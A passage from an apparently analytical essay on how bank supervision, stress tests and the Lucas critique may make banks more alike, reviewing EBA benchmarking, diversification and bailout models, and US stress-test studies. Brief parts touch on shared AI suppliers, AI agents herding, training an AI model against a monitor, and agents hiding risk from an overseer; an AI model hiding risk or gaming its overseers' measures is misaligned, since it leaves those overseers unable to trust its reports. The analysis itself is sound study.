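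Banks' estimates of credit risk have converged somewhat. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) followed 40 banks' estimates of how likely their corporate borrowers were to default. Between 2015 and 2025, the range that contained all but the most extreme banks narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5. The range of the middle half hardly changed, so the narrowing came from outliers moving closer to the rest. The EBA thinks regulators' and supervisors' efforts to make estimation more uniform may explain this. Estimates of how much banks lose when a borrower defaults show no clear trend.

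Peer comparison was probably not the main cause. Here too, a common rule may have had the largest effect. Since 2016, the EBA has issued detailed common standards for these models, and the European Central Bank has carried out its own large review. When the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the latest comparison, they reported in 49% of responses that they had not used it to find new cases of underestimation, often because existing measures already dealt with the problem.

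The convergence is also not necessarily harmful. If the outliers were wrong, moving them toward the middle corrected them. Supervisors judged 10 to 13% of estimates in several types of portfolio to be unjustifiably low, and rarely found more than 5% unjustifiably high. In every asset class, banks' estimates are also higher on average than the actual default rates of the past ten years. This makes a shared underestimate somewhat less likely, though those ten years did not include a banking crisis like that of 2008.

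For trading risks, 43 banks calculate value at risk for the same hypothetical portfolios, so the comparison isolates differences between their models. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) gives an average dispersion of 14%. For example, a bank a quarter of the way up the ranking would report 86 and a bank three quarters of the way up would report 114. Dispersion had risen from 18% in 2020 to 27% in 2021, which the EBA links to volatile markets during the pandemic, so a comparison with 2021 exaggerates the decline. Dispersion in stressed value at risk, which uses data from a past crisis, rose from 21% in 2024 to 27% in 2025.

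Some of the measured convergence comes from better reporting. Dispersion in banks' initial valuations of currency instruments fell from 19% to 3% in one year, mainly because the EBA clarified how to record certain contracts. But banks whose models really do produce similar value-at-risk estimates will reach their limits at about the same time.

The EBA (2026) presented convergence in modelling practices as an improvement when it announced these results, and listed promoting "best practices" among the purposes of the comparison. Promoting best practices without creating preferred methods is hard. Researchers don't know whether the safeguard works. To find out, they would need a record of corrective actions and evidence on whether banks' forecasting errors became more correlated afterwards.

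Meanwhile, many banks are giving up their own models. Banks now use them for less than half of their performing exposures, a smaller share than in 2020, and apply the regulators' standard formula to the rest. The EBA will not compare internal market-risk models in 2026, since most banks that use them are likely to switch to a standard formula. A ban on corrective actions that cause herding does not apply when banks all use the same formula because the rules provide it.

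### Safer banks with the same portfolio

Capital rules reward banks for diversifying. The EBA noted in 2015 that diversification considerably reduces the capital that an internal model requires for a large portfolio. Wagner's *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010) showed that diversification can make each bank safer while making it more likely that they all fail together.

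Suppose two banks can invest in two assets, property loans and business loans. Each asset loses between 0 and 10% of its value in a year, with all losses in that range equally likely, and the two losses are independent. Each bank has enough capital to survive a loss of up to 8%. If one bank holds only property loans and the other only business loans, each fails 20% of the time, and both fail 4% of the time, when both assets lose more than 8%. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, both fail whenever the average loss exceeds 8%, and neither fails otherwise.

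| How each bank divides its money | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| All in one asset, a different one for each bank | 20% | 4% |
| 75% in one asset, 25% in the other | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Half in each asset | 8% | 8% |

Full diversification cuts each bank's chance of failing by more than half but doubles the chance of a joint failure. The best arrangement depends on how much harm a joint failure adds to that of the two failures themselves. If one failure does one unit of harm, the 75–25 split is the best of the three when the added harm is between 2 and 14 units. Below 2, full diversification is better. Wagner concludes that, in general, banks diversify more than is good for society because each bank ignores the extra harm it causes by failing at the same time as others.

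The result depends on the two banks ending up with the same mix of assets. Banks that diversify into different assets, such as loans in different countries, can become safer without becoming alike.

Wagner's mechanism works without visibility or a common rule because banks have their own reasons to diversify, although a rule that rewards diversifying adds to the pressure. An overseer that examined one bank at a time would see only improvement.

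### Too many to let fail

An overseer may also make failing together attractive. In *Too Many to Fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argue that healthy banks can buy a single failed rival, but when many banks fail, buyers are scarce, and rescuing some or all of the failed banks may do less damage than closing them. Banks that expect rescues when many fail have a reason to take the same risks.

Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. If both fail, the authority rescues them and each bank's owners keep an amount *R*. If only one fails, its owners lose everything, and the survivor buys it cheaply and gains *G*. Banks that lend to unrelated industries fail together 1% of the time, and each has a 9% chance of being the sole survivor, so each bank's owners can expect to gain 0.01*R* + 0.09*G* from rescues and takeovers. If both banks lend to the same industry and always fail together,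 the owners can expect 0.10*R*. They do better by lending to the same industry whenever *R* is greater than *G*.

By making the same loans, the banks have raised the chance that they fail together from 1% to 10%, although each bank's own failure rate is still 10%. The authority could remove the incentive to herd by leaving owners with less when it rescues their bank, or by helping surviving banks buy failed ones. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that this incentive is stronger for small banks than for large ones, unlike the more familiar problem of banks that are too big to fail.

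The authority might promise never to rescue anyone, but banks have little reason to believe it, because a rescue is the better choice once many banks have failed. The employer in Prat's model has similar difficulty promising not to look at an employee's decisions.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) shows that the same problem can arise without rescues of particular banks. A central bank can help banks that depend on short-term borrowing by cutting interest rates. The cut helps every borrower but harms the rest of the economy, so the central bank will make it only if enough banks are in trouble. Short-term borrowing is therefore more attractive to a bank when many others also rely on it. A cautious bank gives up profit in good times and gets little from the rate cut in bad ones.

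There is evidence that authorities are more lenient when many banks are in trouble, as these models assume. Brown and Dinç (2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging economies in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. The study does not show that banks chose similar risks in order to benefit from this leniency.

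Rescue incentives depend on banks expecting the authority to respond to the number of failures. This requires very little visibility, since a wave of bank failures is obvious to everyone. More visibility could help if the authority used it to limit common exposures before they caused a crisis. It could also let the authority direct support to the banks that need it, instead of cutting interest rates for all.

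### When banks and authorities use the same AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), Jón Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that as banks and financial authorities adopt AI, it could either steady the financial system or destabilise it, depending partly on the objectives people give it and the severity of the shock. In a crisis, each bank must decide whether to stay in the market or sell and withdraw, and a bank that expects others to withdraw wants to go first. AI systems can make that decision much faster than people, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

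Daníelsson and Uthemann also expect a few suppliers to dominate the market for financial AI, because building these systems takes scarce data, computing power and skilled staff. Banks that buy from the same supplier may come to see risks in the same way. If the authorities buy from it too, they may overlook the weakness that the banks share. Seeing every bank's positions in full would not solve this problem, because the supervisor's system would have the same blind spot as the systems that chose those positions.

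Daníelsson and Uthemann want authorities to develop their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms, so that supervisors can test how firms would react to a shock or a policy. They also suggest emergency lending that starts automatically, because officials may respond too slowly. Automatic lending could stop a run before it spreads, but it would make help more predictable. If the lending starts only when many banks are in trouble, it would strengthen the incentive that Acharya and Yorulmazer describe.

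AI agents might also converge by following one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's theoretical model, agents that defer more to their peers under stress begin to move together even without a common shock. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that authorities should limit dependence on any single underlying model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk afterwards.

To limit that dependence, supervisors would first have to know about it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a bank may buy an AI system that one company trained and another adapted, possibly without either company passing on what it knows about the system's risks. Two banks with different suppliers could then rely on the same underlying model without realising it, and a supervisor that questioned only the banks would not find out. Reed and colleagues therefore argue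 that regulation should extend to the companies that develop and adapt the AI.

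## Does the Lucas critique show that watching changes what is watched?

Overseers judge agents with models built on past behaviour. If a new rule changes that behaviour, the models can be wrong just when the overseer relies on them. Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique. It supports the idea that watching agents changes their behaviour, but only under certain conditions, and it doesn't show that the change makes them fail together.

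### Behaviour depends on the rule

When Lucas wrote, economists compared policies by running them through large statistical models of the economy. In Lucas's notation, such a model has the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ),

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, such as a tax rate, and ε is a random shock. The parameters θ describe how people behave, for example how much more firms invest when machines become cheaper. An economist estimates θ from past data, puts a different policy into the equation and reads off the result.

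This works only if θ stays the same under the new policy. Lucas objected that people base their decisions partly on what they expect policy to be. Policy follows a rule of its own,

*x*ₜ = *G*(*y*ₜ, λ, ηₜ),

where λ describes the rule and η is another random shock. People who understand the rule adapt to it, so θ depends on λ. A change of rule therefore affects the economy directly, through *x*, and also by changing how people respond. Data from the old rule reveal θ only for the old λ.

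One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machines. Hall and Jorgenson had implicitly assumed, when estimating how tax changes affect investment, that firms expected each change to be permanent. But governments make such credits temporary in recessions so that firms hurry to buy before the credit ends.

Lucas assumed that capital costs firms 14% a year and that machines lose 15% of their value each year. Using a machine that costs 100 therefore costs a firm 29 a year, leaving other taxes aside. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of machines to 90 and the yearly cost by a tenth, or 2.9. If the credit instead lasts one year at a time, with gaps averaging five years, a firm that buys in a credit year pays 90, and a year later its worn machine is worth 85 because new ones cost 100 again. Its cost for the year is 17.6. In a year without the credit, the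 cost is 30.7, because the credit may return and lower the value of the machine. The temporary credit therefore saves the firm 13.1, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit does, and in Lucas's model its effect on investment is larger in the same proportion.

In this example, λ is the chance that the credit starts or stops, and θ is how strongly investment responds to it. Lucas thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust. Even so, an economist with perfect data on permanent credits would badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

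A model can fail in this way even if its forecasts are good. Forecasters adjust their equations as behaviour drifts, which keeps their predictions for the next few quarters accurate. Lucas argued that this accuracy is no evidence that the same equations work for comparing policies.

A stress test is also a rule. Suppose a supervisor finds that banks have lost 2% on one type of property loan in past recessions and sets a low capital requirement for such loans. Banks then have a reason to make more of them, including to weaker borrowers who still fit the category. In the next recession the loss may be 3%, even though the supervisor measured past losses correctly.

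In Lucas's argument, seeing more matters only if it changes the rule that agents face. If a supervisor collects more data but treats every bank exactly as before, and the banks know this, λ is the same and there is no reason for θ to change. But agents who care about the overseer's opinion, like the loan officers who all answered "sound", face a new rule as soon as the overseer can see more of what they do.

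Lucas thought that governments that want to predict how people will respond to a policy should follow clear, announced rules, because outsiders can predict the response only if they and the people affected understand the policy in the same way. This is an argument for disclosing the criteria, but it concerns predictability, not safety. Banks that know a test in detail might respond quite predictably by all taking the same risk that the test doesn't cover.

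### Goodhart's law and performative prediction

People often cite the Lucas critique together with Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. For example, suppose banks with plenty of cash have rarely failed, mainly because cautious managers like to hold cash. If a supervisor requires every bank to hold as much, reckless managers will do so too, and cash will no longer show which banks are cautious. The Lucas critique explains why a regularity can break down in this way and, if people understand the new rule, might help economists work out what will replace it.

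In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues formalised a related problem they called performative prediction, in which people can change an outcome by acting on a prediction of it. A model is performatively stable if its predictions fit the outcomes that follow from acting on them, so retraining it on those outcomes would leave it unchanged.

Unlike Goodhart's law, performativity can strengthen a regularity. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites MacKenzie and Millo's research on how the Black-Scholes-Merton option-pricing model "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

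A prediction that makes itself true can still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be well calibrated to the outcomes it shapes but still have the highest possible performative risk, meaning its average error once people have reacted to it. For example, depositors might trust a supervisor so completely that each bank's chance of failing becomes whatever the supervisor publishes. If the supervisor publishes 50% for every bank, half of them fail, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If the supervisor had published zero, no bank would have failed and every forecast would have been exactly right. An overseer whose forecasts keep coming true may therefore have produced a needlessly bad outcome.

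Performative prediction also doesn't require anyone to anticipate a rule. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention and studies cases where the model affects outcomes only through its predictions. A borrower who has never heard of a bank's credit model may default because the model predicted a high risk and the bank therefore charged a high interest rate. Likewise, training an AI model against a monitor can change the model whether or not it expects to be watched.

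### Most decisions are not new rules

Sims (2007) recalls in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists, maybe most, took the Lucas critique to mean that choosing policy from month to month was trivial or irrelevant. They thought economists should compare only policy rules.

Christopher Sims had been arguing against this view since *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982). He objected that governments rarely adopt a new rule once and for all. People who have seen policy change before expect it to change again, and have some idea of how likely each possible policy is. An apparently new rule may be one they had already considered possible, in which case their behaviour need not shift as Lucas described. The view also has a problem of consistency, because people who believe the current rule is permanent must think any change to it impossible.

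Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when a decision is small enough for old data to remain a good guide. They call an intervention modest if it does not significantly change people's beliefs about which policy regime they live under. In their model, the money supply grows by an average of about 3% a year in one regime and 13% in the other. People can't see which regime is in force, so they have to infer it from how fast the money supply grows.

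People in the model begin 98% sure that they are in the low-growth regime. In one simulation, the central bank increases the money supply slightly faster than usual every month for four years. People gradually become almost certain that the regime has changed, and by the end this change in beliefs has reduced output by nearly 4%, cancelling out the direct boost. In another simulation, the central bank applies the same total stimulus within four months. People quickly conclude that the regime has changed, but return to their old belief when the stimulus stops. After four years, their temporary change in belief has had very little effect on output.

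A small but lasting change can therefore disrupt old relations more than a large but brief one. How much the regimes differ also matters. When Leeper and Zha based the two regimes on American data, with average growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, even the four-year stimulus hardly changed people's beliefs. They concluded that many of the decisions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest.

Economists still rely on Leeper and Zha's argument that people take a long time to notice small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses it to defend a way of choosing policy from the estimated effects of past surprises. The paper concedes that the method is open to the Lucas critique, because people would notice if the surprises kept pointing the same way.

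The defence is weaker for bank supervision. A harsh but isolated inspection may do little to change how banks behave, while a slight advantage for one kind of loan can change it a great deal if banks expect the advantage to last. Stress tests are closer to the lasting kind, since banks face them regularly.

### Looking for the shift in data

If the Lucas critique matters in practice, statistical relations should break when policy rules change. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, looked at all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence to substantiate the critique. They also tested it on British money demand by checking for super exogeneity, which means that a relation's parameters stay the same when the process driving its explanatory variables changes. The test gave evidence against the critique, and they report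 that numerous other studies found the same for other relations.

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, challenged these tests by simulating an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important. The super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples, so a failure to find that relations had changed is weak evidence that they stayed the same.

*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) used different simulations to study the same puzzle. Estimates suggested that the Fed had changed how it set interest rates over the decades, yet simple models that ignored expectations often seemed stable. Rudebusch simulated economies in which people looked ahead and the central bank changed its rule halfway through, so the critique was true by construction. He then applied a standard test for a break, which gives a false alarm about 5% of the time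 when nothing has changed. Across 18 combinations of economy, rule change and equation, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest was about 16%.

These results seem to support Lindé, since a test that detects a real change 6% of the time is hardly better than one that ignores the data. But Rudebusch also measured the size of the changes and found that the estimated relations differed only modestly from one rule to another, which would explain why the test rarely detected them. He added that such tests do detect breaks elsewhere, including in the Fed's own rule, and criticised Lindé's simulated economy as a poor match for the real one.

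The size of the effect depends on how strongly people's decisions respond to policy. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the detection rate rose to 45% in one case. He also warned that a model that stayed stable under past changes might not be suitable for judging rules that have never been tried. When the Fed began stress testing in 2009, no earlier test had shown how banks would respond, so Rudebusch's reassuring results for monetary policy cannot be assumed to apply to stress testing.

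According to Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, standard tests can miss a policy change's effect on an empirical relation because they assume that the random errors in the relation are equally large before and after the change. A new policy rule can alter the size of those errors as well as the relation itself.

Economists responded to Lucas by building models around people's aims and expectations, which a change of policy shouldn't alter. But in 1999, Estrella and Fuhrer found that some of these forward-looking models might be less stable than backward-looking ones that fitted the data better. So an overseer can't solve the problem just by modelling agents' motives, because it may get the motives wrong.

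Successful policy can also hide a relation that still exists. The Phillips curve describes the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) discusses McLeay and Tenreyro's finding that the curve looks flatter in the data when central banks are better at stabilising inflation. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to push up prices, low unemployment will rarely precede high inflation. Vansteenberghe presents this flattening as a visible example of the Lucas critique, which formal tests had failed to detect.

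Supervisors can make the same mistake. If a supervisor makes banks with risky loans hold just enough extra capital to offset the risk, those banks will fail no more often than others. The loans will then look harmless in the data. If the supervisor therefore drops the requirement, the failures will return.

Some of the most important behaviour may never appear in the data. Vansteenberghe cites Cochrane's argument that data cannot show how a central bank would respond to situations that never occur under its policy. Similarly, data from calm years do not show how an authority would treat banks if many failed at once, even though banks' expectations about this can affect the risks they take.

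### When past data can still answer

Economists can sometimes evaluate a new policy rule without data from a period when it was in force. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that the effects of past policy surprises can be enough. This requires that the economy respond roughly in proportion to the size of a policy change, and that people care only about the path they expect policy to take, not about the rule behind it.

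Suppose a central bank is considering a new rule for setting interest rates. Past interest-rate surprises have changed people's expectations of future rates, some briefly and others more gradually. A researcher who has measured the effects of many such surprises can combine them to match the path of rates people would expect under the new rule, then add up the effects. An earlier method by Sims and Zha used a new surprise in each period, so people in the calculation never came to expect the new rule. McKay and Wolf put all the surprises at the start, so expectations change at once.

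In principle, the method may need a separate surprise for every period ahead, but researchers have only a few. Using two well-known series of monetary surprises, McKay and Wolf closely approximated several alternative rules for the shock they studied, but not a fixed interest rate.

The method fails in many models where policymakers and the public have different information. In those models, a policy decision also reveals something about what the policymaker knows, so people respond to that information as well as to the expected path of policy. This is a serious limitation for an overseer such as a bank supervisor, because banks know things about their loans that the supervisor doesn't, and the supervisor knows things about other banks that they don't. If a supervisor starts testing a certain type of loan, banks learn how much capital they will need for it and may also infer that the supervisor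 has seen trouble elsewhere.

McKay and Wolf also consider their method less suitable for policies that permanently change the economy's average state, such as a new inflation target. A lasting increase in what an overseer can see may well be a change of this kind.

### From adapting to failing together

The firms in Lucas's example all respond to the tax credit in the same way, but none of them fails as a result. Lucas's argument doesn't establish that agents become more alike or that their shared behavior is dangerous. Some rules would make them safer. If a supervisor begins to charge banks for a risk it used to overlook, the Lucas critique predicts that they will take less of it.

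Adaptation leads to fragility only under further assumptions. Suppose ten firms can each move some of their risk out of the overseer's sight. A firm gains *b* for each unit it moves, perhaps because it then needs less capital. Moving *s* units costs it *cs*²/2, where *c* is a cost parameter, not the probability of a shared shock. Each further unit costs more to move because the firm hides the easiest risks first. Its net gain, *bs* − *cs*²/2, is largest when *s* = *b*/*c*. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 4, each firm hides 0.5 units. If the overseer's measure misses only one kind of risk, the ten firms together hold 5 units of the same untested risk.

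If each firm's position had instead been +0.5 or −0.5 at random, firms with −0.5 would gain when firms with +0.5 lose. The total would average zero and typically differ from zero by about 1.6 (0.5 times the square root of ten). The shared incentive has therefore roughly tripled the group's exposure without enlarging any firm's position. With a hundred firms, the exposure would be 50 instead of about 5.

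This result depends on the firms having only one place to hide risk. If there were five unrelated untested risks and two firms took each, the firms would hide just as much in total, but the typical swing in their combined results would be less than half as large. If the overseer then learned to measure four of the five, it could make matters worse, because all ten firms might move into the fifth.

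More visibility also changes the incentives. It usually makes hiding harder, which raises *c*, but it also lets the overseer penalise visible risks more accurately or more heavily, which can raise *b*. The total hidden risk is 10*b*/*c*, so it grows only if *b* rises by a larger proportion than *c*. If *b* rises from 2 to 3 and *c* from 4 to 8, the total falls from 5 to 3.75. If *c* rises only to 5, the total grows to 6. The Lucas critique is a reason to expect a response to both changes, but only evidence from actual banks or AI systems can show which is stronger.

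### When some firms hide more than others

If all ten firms hide the same amount of risk, say 0.5 units each, the overseer can still rank them correctly and send its inspectors to the riskiest ones. A firm with a true risk of 3.0 reports 2.5, and one with a true risk of 2.8 reports 2.3. But the reports understate the group's total risk by 5 units, and the overseer can't detect this by comparing the firms with one another.

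If firms have different incentives to hide risk, ranking them by reported risk becomes less reliable. Suppose one firm has a risk of 3.0 and another has a risk of 2.8. Hiding is easy for the first, which hides 0.9, and hard for the second, which hides 0.1. They report 2.1 and 2.7, so the overseer inspects the less risky firm.

Firms still share the exposure even if some game the test more than others. The following table covers the case where the untested risk materialises and costs a firm 10 for each unit it holds.

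| | All hide 0.5 | Five hide 0.9, five hide 0.1 | +0.5 or −0.5 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total untested risk | 5 | 5 | typically 1.6 in either direction |
| Do reports rank the firms correctly? | Yes | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Failures if each firm can absorb a loss of 4 | 10 | 5 | about 5 |
| Failures if each firm can absorb a loss of 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When all the firms hide the same amount, they either all survive or all fail. Whether that is worse than hiding different amounts depends on their capital. Identical firms are safer than unequal ones if they have enough capital to absorb a loss of 6, but if they can absorb only 4, they all fail and none is left to take over the others' business.

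In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model agents who differ in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can game a measure. As the rewards for looking good increase, an agent's behaviour reveals more about its ability to game and less about what it would naturally do. They also find that showing agents' behaviour to additional observers can leave the existing observers less well informed.

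Publishing banks' reports could have this effect. Suppose five of ten banks can't hide any risk, and the other five each hide one unit when only the supervisor reads their reports. If true risk has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the ability to hide it, differences in gaming account for 20% of the variance in reported risk. The supervisor then publishes the reports, and creditors reward low reported risk as much as the supervisor does. The banks that can hide risk now gain twice as much from each hidden unit, so they hide two units each. Gaming then accounts for 50% of the variance, and the supervisor learns less from the reports than when it alone read them. If these banks all hide the same kind of risk, their shared exposure also doubles, from 5 units to 10.

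## Did US banks become more alike once they were stress-tested?

US banks offer the closest thing to a direct test of whether closer watching makes the agents being watched more alike. After the 2008 financial crisis, the largest banks had to report much more to the Federal Reserve and take an annual stress test. Most smaller banks did not, so researchers can compare the two groups before and after the change.

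### What changed after 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the Fed's 2009 emergency stress test an annual legal requirement. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets also had to send the Fed details of almost every business loan above $1 million, including the borrower's credit rating, industry and region. The Fed tested all these banks against the same severe scenario and could stop those that did poorly from paying dividends or buying back shares. According to Fortune's *Where the stress tests failed* (2012), the Fed told four banks that year, including Citigroup, to rethink their plans for dividends or buybacks.

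Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets ran the test themselves under the regulators' scenarios and did not have to file the loan-by-loan reports. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold for testing from $10 billion to $250 billion, though the Fed can still test banks above $100 billion.

### Share prices began to move together

Gandhi and Purnanandam studied 50 tested and 172 untested banks whose shares traded continuously from 1995 to 2020. They took each bank's daily return, removed the part that followed the stock market as a whole, and measured how closely the remainder moved with that of every other bank. Across all banks, the average correlation between pairs was 0.01 to 0.10 from 1987 to 2008 and 0.10 to 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. It climbed to about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Insurers and other financial firms showed no such rise, and neither did any of twelve other industries.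 A single common factor accounted for 13% of the variation in banks' market-adjusted returns in 2012 and 46% in 2019.

Their model with two risky assets shows how a test could have this effect. Suppose that property loans lose 15% in the Fed's recession and farm loans lose 5%, and that a bank may lose at most 8% in the test. A bank that is good at property lending and would like to put 80% of its money there can now put in only 30%. A bank that prefers farm loans and holds 20% in property does not have to change. The gap between the two banks' property shares falls from 60 percentage points to 10. The test includes no drought, so the risk of drought does not discourage the first bank from moving into farm loans.

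If the recession in the scenario were half as severe, the property lender would lose only 6.5% and neither bank would have to shift its lending. Harsher scenarios and higher costs of failing therefore make banks more alike in the model. But a test can also make them less alike. Gandhi and Purnanandam simulated 1,000 banks with different skills. When the tested factor accounted for little of the loans' total risk, the test left banks freer to specialise, and they were less alike than banks that managed their own risk.

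If the model is right, banks that fail the test should change the most. Eight banks in the sample failed or passed only conditionally, and their correlation with other tested banks then rose by about another 0.04. But banks could fail for reasons unrelated to their loans. Citigroup, for example, failed in 2014 because of weaknesses in its internal processes (Glasserman and Tangirala 2015, *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*). Such a bank has no direct reason to change its lending, and with only eight banks, a few cases like this would affect the estimate.

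Tested banks' share prices also began to respond more alike to five of six variables from the Fed's scenarios, compared with those of untested banks. As the model predicts, the change was largest for the most volatile of the six, expected stock market volatility. The exception was house prices, even though a housing slump is central to the Fed's scenario.

For the system to become more fragile, tested banks would also have to share a risk that the test misses. To look for one, Gandhi and Purnanandam built a portfolio of shares whose returns were uncorrelated with a summary of twelve economic and financial series used in the test scenarios. After 2013, sensitivity to this portfolio rose more at tested banks than at untested ones. This is weak evidence of such a risk, because untested banks' sensitivity also rose and, by the paper's simplest estimate, remained higher. It is also unclear what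 real danger the portfolio represents.

### What the banks held

Share prices reflect what investors believe, so it helps to look at the loans themselves. Bräuning and Fillat (2019), in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, used the confidential loan reports of 19 banks that had taken the annual test since 2012. They sorted each bank's loans into *K* categories, such as credit ratings, and calculated the share α of the portfolio in each. The distance between banks *i* and *j* is

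*d*ᵢⱼ = √[(1/*K*) Σₖ (αᵢ(*k*) − αⱼ(*k*))²],

and their similarity is

1 − (*d*ᵢⱼ − *d*min) / (*d*max − *d*min),

where *d*min and *d*max are the smallest and largest distances observed. The most similar pair scores one and the least similar pair scores zero.

Suppose one bank has 50% of its loans in high ratings, 30% in medium and 20% in low, while another has 20%, 30% and 50%. The distance between them is 0.245, which gives a similarity of 0.51 if distances range from 0 to 0.5. If the banks move to 40–30–30 and 30–30–40, the distance falls to 0.08 and their similarity rises to 0.84.

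Between 2011 and 2017, the average similarity of stress-tested banks across broad types of asset rose by about 5%, while similarity among large banks outside the test hardly changed. Among business loans, similarity by credit rating and by region rose by nearly 10%, mainly because the most unusual banks moved closer to the rest. Similarity by industry rose less, and similarity by maturity showed no trend.

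This pattern partly fits the idea that banks were adapting to the test. The Fed had disclosed that its model estimates a business borrower's chance of default from the borrower's industry and the bank's internal rating. That description does not mention maturity or region. Banks converged clearly on ratings and did not converge on maturity, as the idea would predict. But they converged more on region than on industry, which does not fit.

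The size of the change is hard to interpret because, as Bräuning and Fillat caution, the measure has no natural unit. In the example above, similarity would rise by 5% if the 30-point gaps between the two banks narrowed to about 28 points. That would hardly change the chance that both banks fail in the same year.

The 19 banks also spread their loans more widely, but in similar ways, so their combined portfolio became more concentrated. Suppose one bank lends only in the East and another of equal size lends only in the West. A standard index of concentration, the sum of squared shares, is 1 for each bank and 0.5 for the two together. If both then put 70% of their loans in the East and 30% in the West, the index falls from 1 to 0.58 for each bank but rises from 0.5 to 0.58 for the pair. Bräuning and Fillat note that greater concentration need not mean greater risk, because the banks may have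 concentrated on safer borrowers.

Kirimhan, Nazlioglu and Payne (2024), in *Are stress-tested banks in the United States becoming similar?*, found that tested banks converged on many measures, including profitability, asset quality, default risk and estimated contributions to systemic risk. When they compared tested banks with others to isolate the effect of the tests, they reported causal evidence only for income diversification, which is how banks spread their income across sources. Gandhi and Purnanandam also found that tested banks' sources of income had become more alike.

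### The same test every year

Banks can adapt to a test more easily if it changes little from year to year. Glasserman and Tangirala compared the losses that the Fed projected for each bank and type of loan in 2013 and 2014, and found a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is partly due to size, since the largest banks lose the most dollars in any scenario. Loss rates, which remove the effect of size, had a correlation of 0.74, or 0.90 without one extreme value. Both figures were higher than for the previous pair of years.

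The scenarios within a single year also differed mainly in severity. In 2014, the Fed published results for two stress scenarios, each of which set 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers. Yet for the average bank, loss rates in the milder scenario accounted for 96% of the variation in loss rates across loan types in the harsher one. Bank of America's losses, for example, were a little over 25% higher in the harsher scenario for every type of loan.

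Glasserman and Tangirala worry that routine stress testing will lead banks to prepare for one particular test and create risks that are harder to detect. They did not look for such risks, however, and their results also have a harmless explanation. If a bank's loans and the Fed's scenario both change slowly, its projected losses should too.

The banks' results also became more alike. Gandhi and Purnanandam tracked the lowest capital ratio the Fed projected for each of 18 banks. The standard deviation of these ratios fell from over 2 percentage points in 2013 to just over 1 in 2018. This could have happened because banks chose similar loans, or because weak banks raised more capital and caught up with the strong ones.

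### Did the tests cause the change?

Gandhi and Purnanandam's estimates show that correlation also rose among untested banks, although they describe the rise as absent there. In their simplest comparison, the average correlation after 2013 rose by 0.19 among untested banks and by 0.29 among tested banks, so the increase among untested banks was about two thirds as large. After they allowed for size, debt and the year, the extra increase among tested banks was 0.07, down from 0.10.

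Low interest rates may explain much of the shared part of the rise in correlation. Most banks earn money on the gap between what they charge borrowers and what they pay depositors, and near-zero rates squeeze that gap. News about future rates can then move all bank shares together even if no bank has changed its loans. Gandhi and Purnanandam reply that the Fed's unusual monetary policy began in 2008, well before the correlation rose, and affected untested banks too. This is a good argument that monetary policy does not explain the extra 0.07 to 0.10, but it leaves the other 0.19 unexplained.

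Even the extra increase may have other causes. The tested banks are by definition the larger ones, and other post-crisis rules that applied mainly to larger banks could have made them more alike without any stress test. Some of the convergence also predates the annual tests. Bräuning and Fillat show that the share prices of thirteen very large financial firms had been moving more closely together since about 1994, when Congress let banks open branches across state lines. The correlation rose sharply around 2010 and then stayed near 0.6.

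In *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* (2020), Bräuning and Fillat used loan data to compare different banks' lending to the same borrower, so that a change in the borrower's need for credit could not explain the difference. Banks with poor test results cut back on the kinds of loan that had contributed most to their projected losses, but did not increase the kinds that did well in the test. Firms that relied on these banks could not replace the lost credit and invested less, which also suggests that the change began with the banks.

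Bräuning and Fillat ended their data in 2016 to keep other capital rules out of the comparison, as they explain in *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (2021). The later journal version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (2025), found the same shift among assets that count equally towards ordinary capital requirements. Together, these results make a fairly strong case that the tests changed what banks lent, but a much weaker one that the tests caused most of the rise in share-price correlation.

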